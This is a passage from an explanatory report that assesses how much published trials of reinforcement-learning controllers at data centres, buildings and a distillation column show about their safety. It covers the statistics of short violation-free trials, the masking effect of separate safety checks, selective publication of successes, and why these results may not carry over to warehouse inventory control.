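| Google server floor | 1 day | A week of PID control | Time near the targets, but no count of violations |
| Google data centres | 9 months | Performance before AI control | None |
| University and commercial complex | 3 months each | Old rules on alternate days | Similar rate to the old rules, for one site |
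| Distillation column | 35 days, then almost a year in all | Manual control | A statement that no problems occurred |
| Gas plant | Not stated | Not stated | None |

Even a perfect record over these periods would leave a lot of uncertainty. If violations at a plant occur at random and at a steady rate, 35 days without one shows, with 99% confidence, only that they occur less than once every 7.6 days on average. A full year without one shows that they occur less than once every 79 days. To show with the same confidence that a column overflows less than once every ten years, the company would need 46 years without an overflow.

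A safe record also reflects both the policy and its safeguards. If a policy proposes a dangerous action once a week and a separate check stops 99% of them, a violation happens about once in two years. A 35-day test then has a 95% chance of showing no violations, so it would probably not distinguish this policy from one that never proposed a dangerous action. Readers could tell the two apart if the companies published how often a check changed an action and how often the fallback took over, but none of these reports includes those counts.

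This matters to anyone who wants to remove a safeguard or use the same policy at a site with weaker ones. It may not matter much to a company that keeps all its safeguards, because the company only needs the system as a whole to be safe.

Companies also choose which trials to report. Suppose 20 companies each run a 35-day trial of a policy that causes a violation every 50 days on average. About ten of the trials will have no violation. If only those ten companies publish, the public record will contain ten successes and no failures. Yokogawa sells the algorithm it describes and Trane sells building controls, so both have a commercial reason to publicise successes. The paper on Google's server floor was peer-reviewed for the NeurIPS conference, but reviewers can judge a method without being able to inspect the site. Luo and colleagues' account is more credible than the press releases because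 it describes violations, contradictory limits and software faults. They also note that most research on RL for heating and cooling never leaves simulation.

None of these sites is a warehouse, and the reports don't document any overflow caused by a deployed RL controller. Amazon tested its capacity prices in a simulation based on past sales. The reports therefore can't show whether or how often RL overfills real warehouses.

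The safeguards at these sites may also work less well in a warehouse. When the old rules take over a chiller plant, they can start to correct the water temperature within minutes. In a warehouse with a lead time of several days, switching to a fallback only after stock exceeds its limit is too late. The fallback would have to count goods in transit and take over days earlier.
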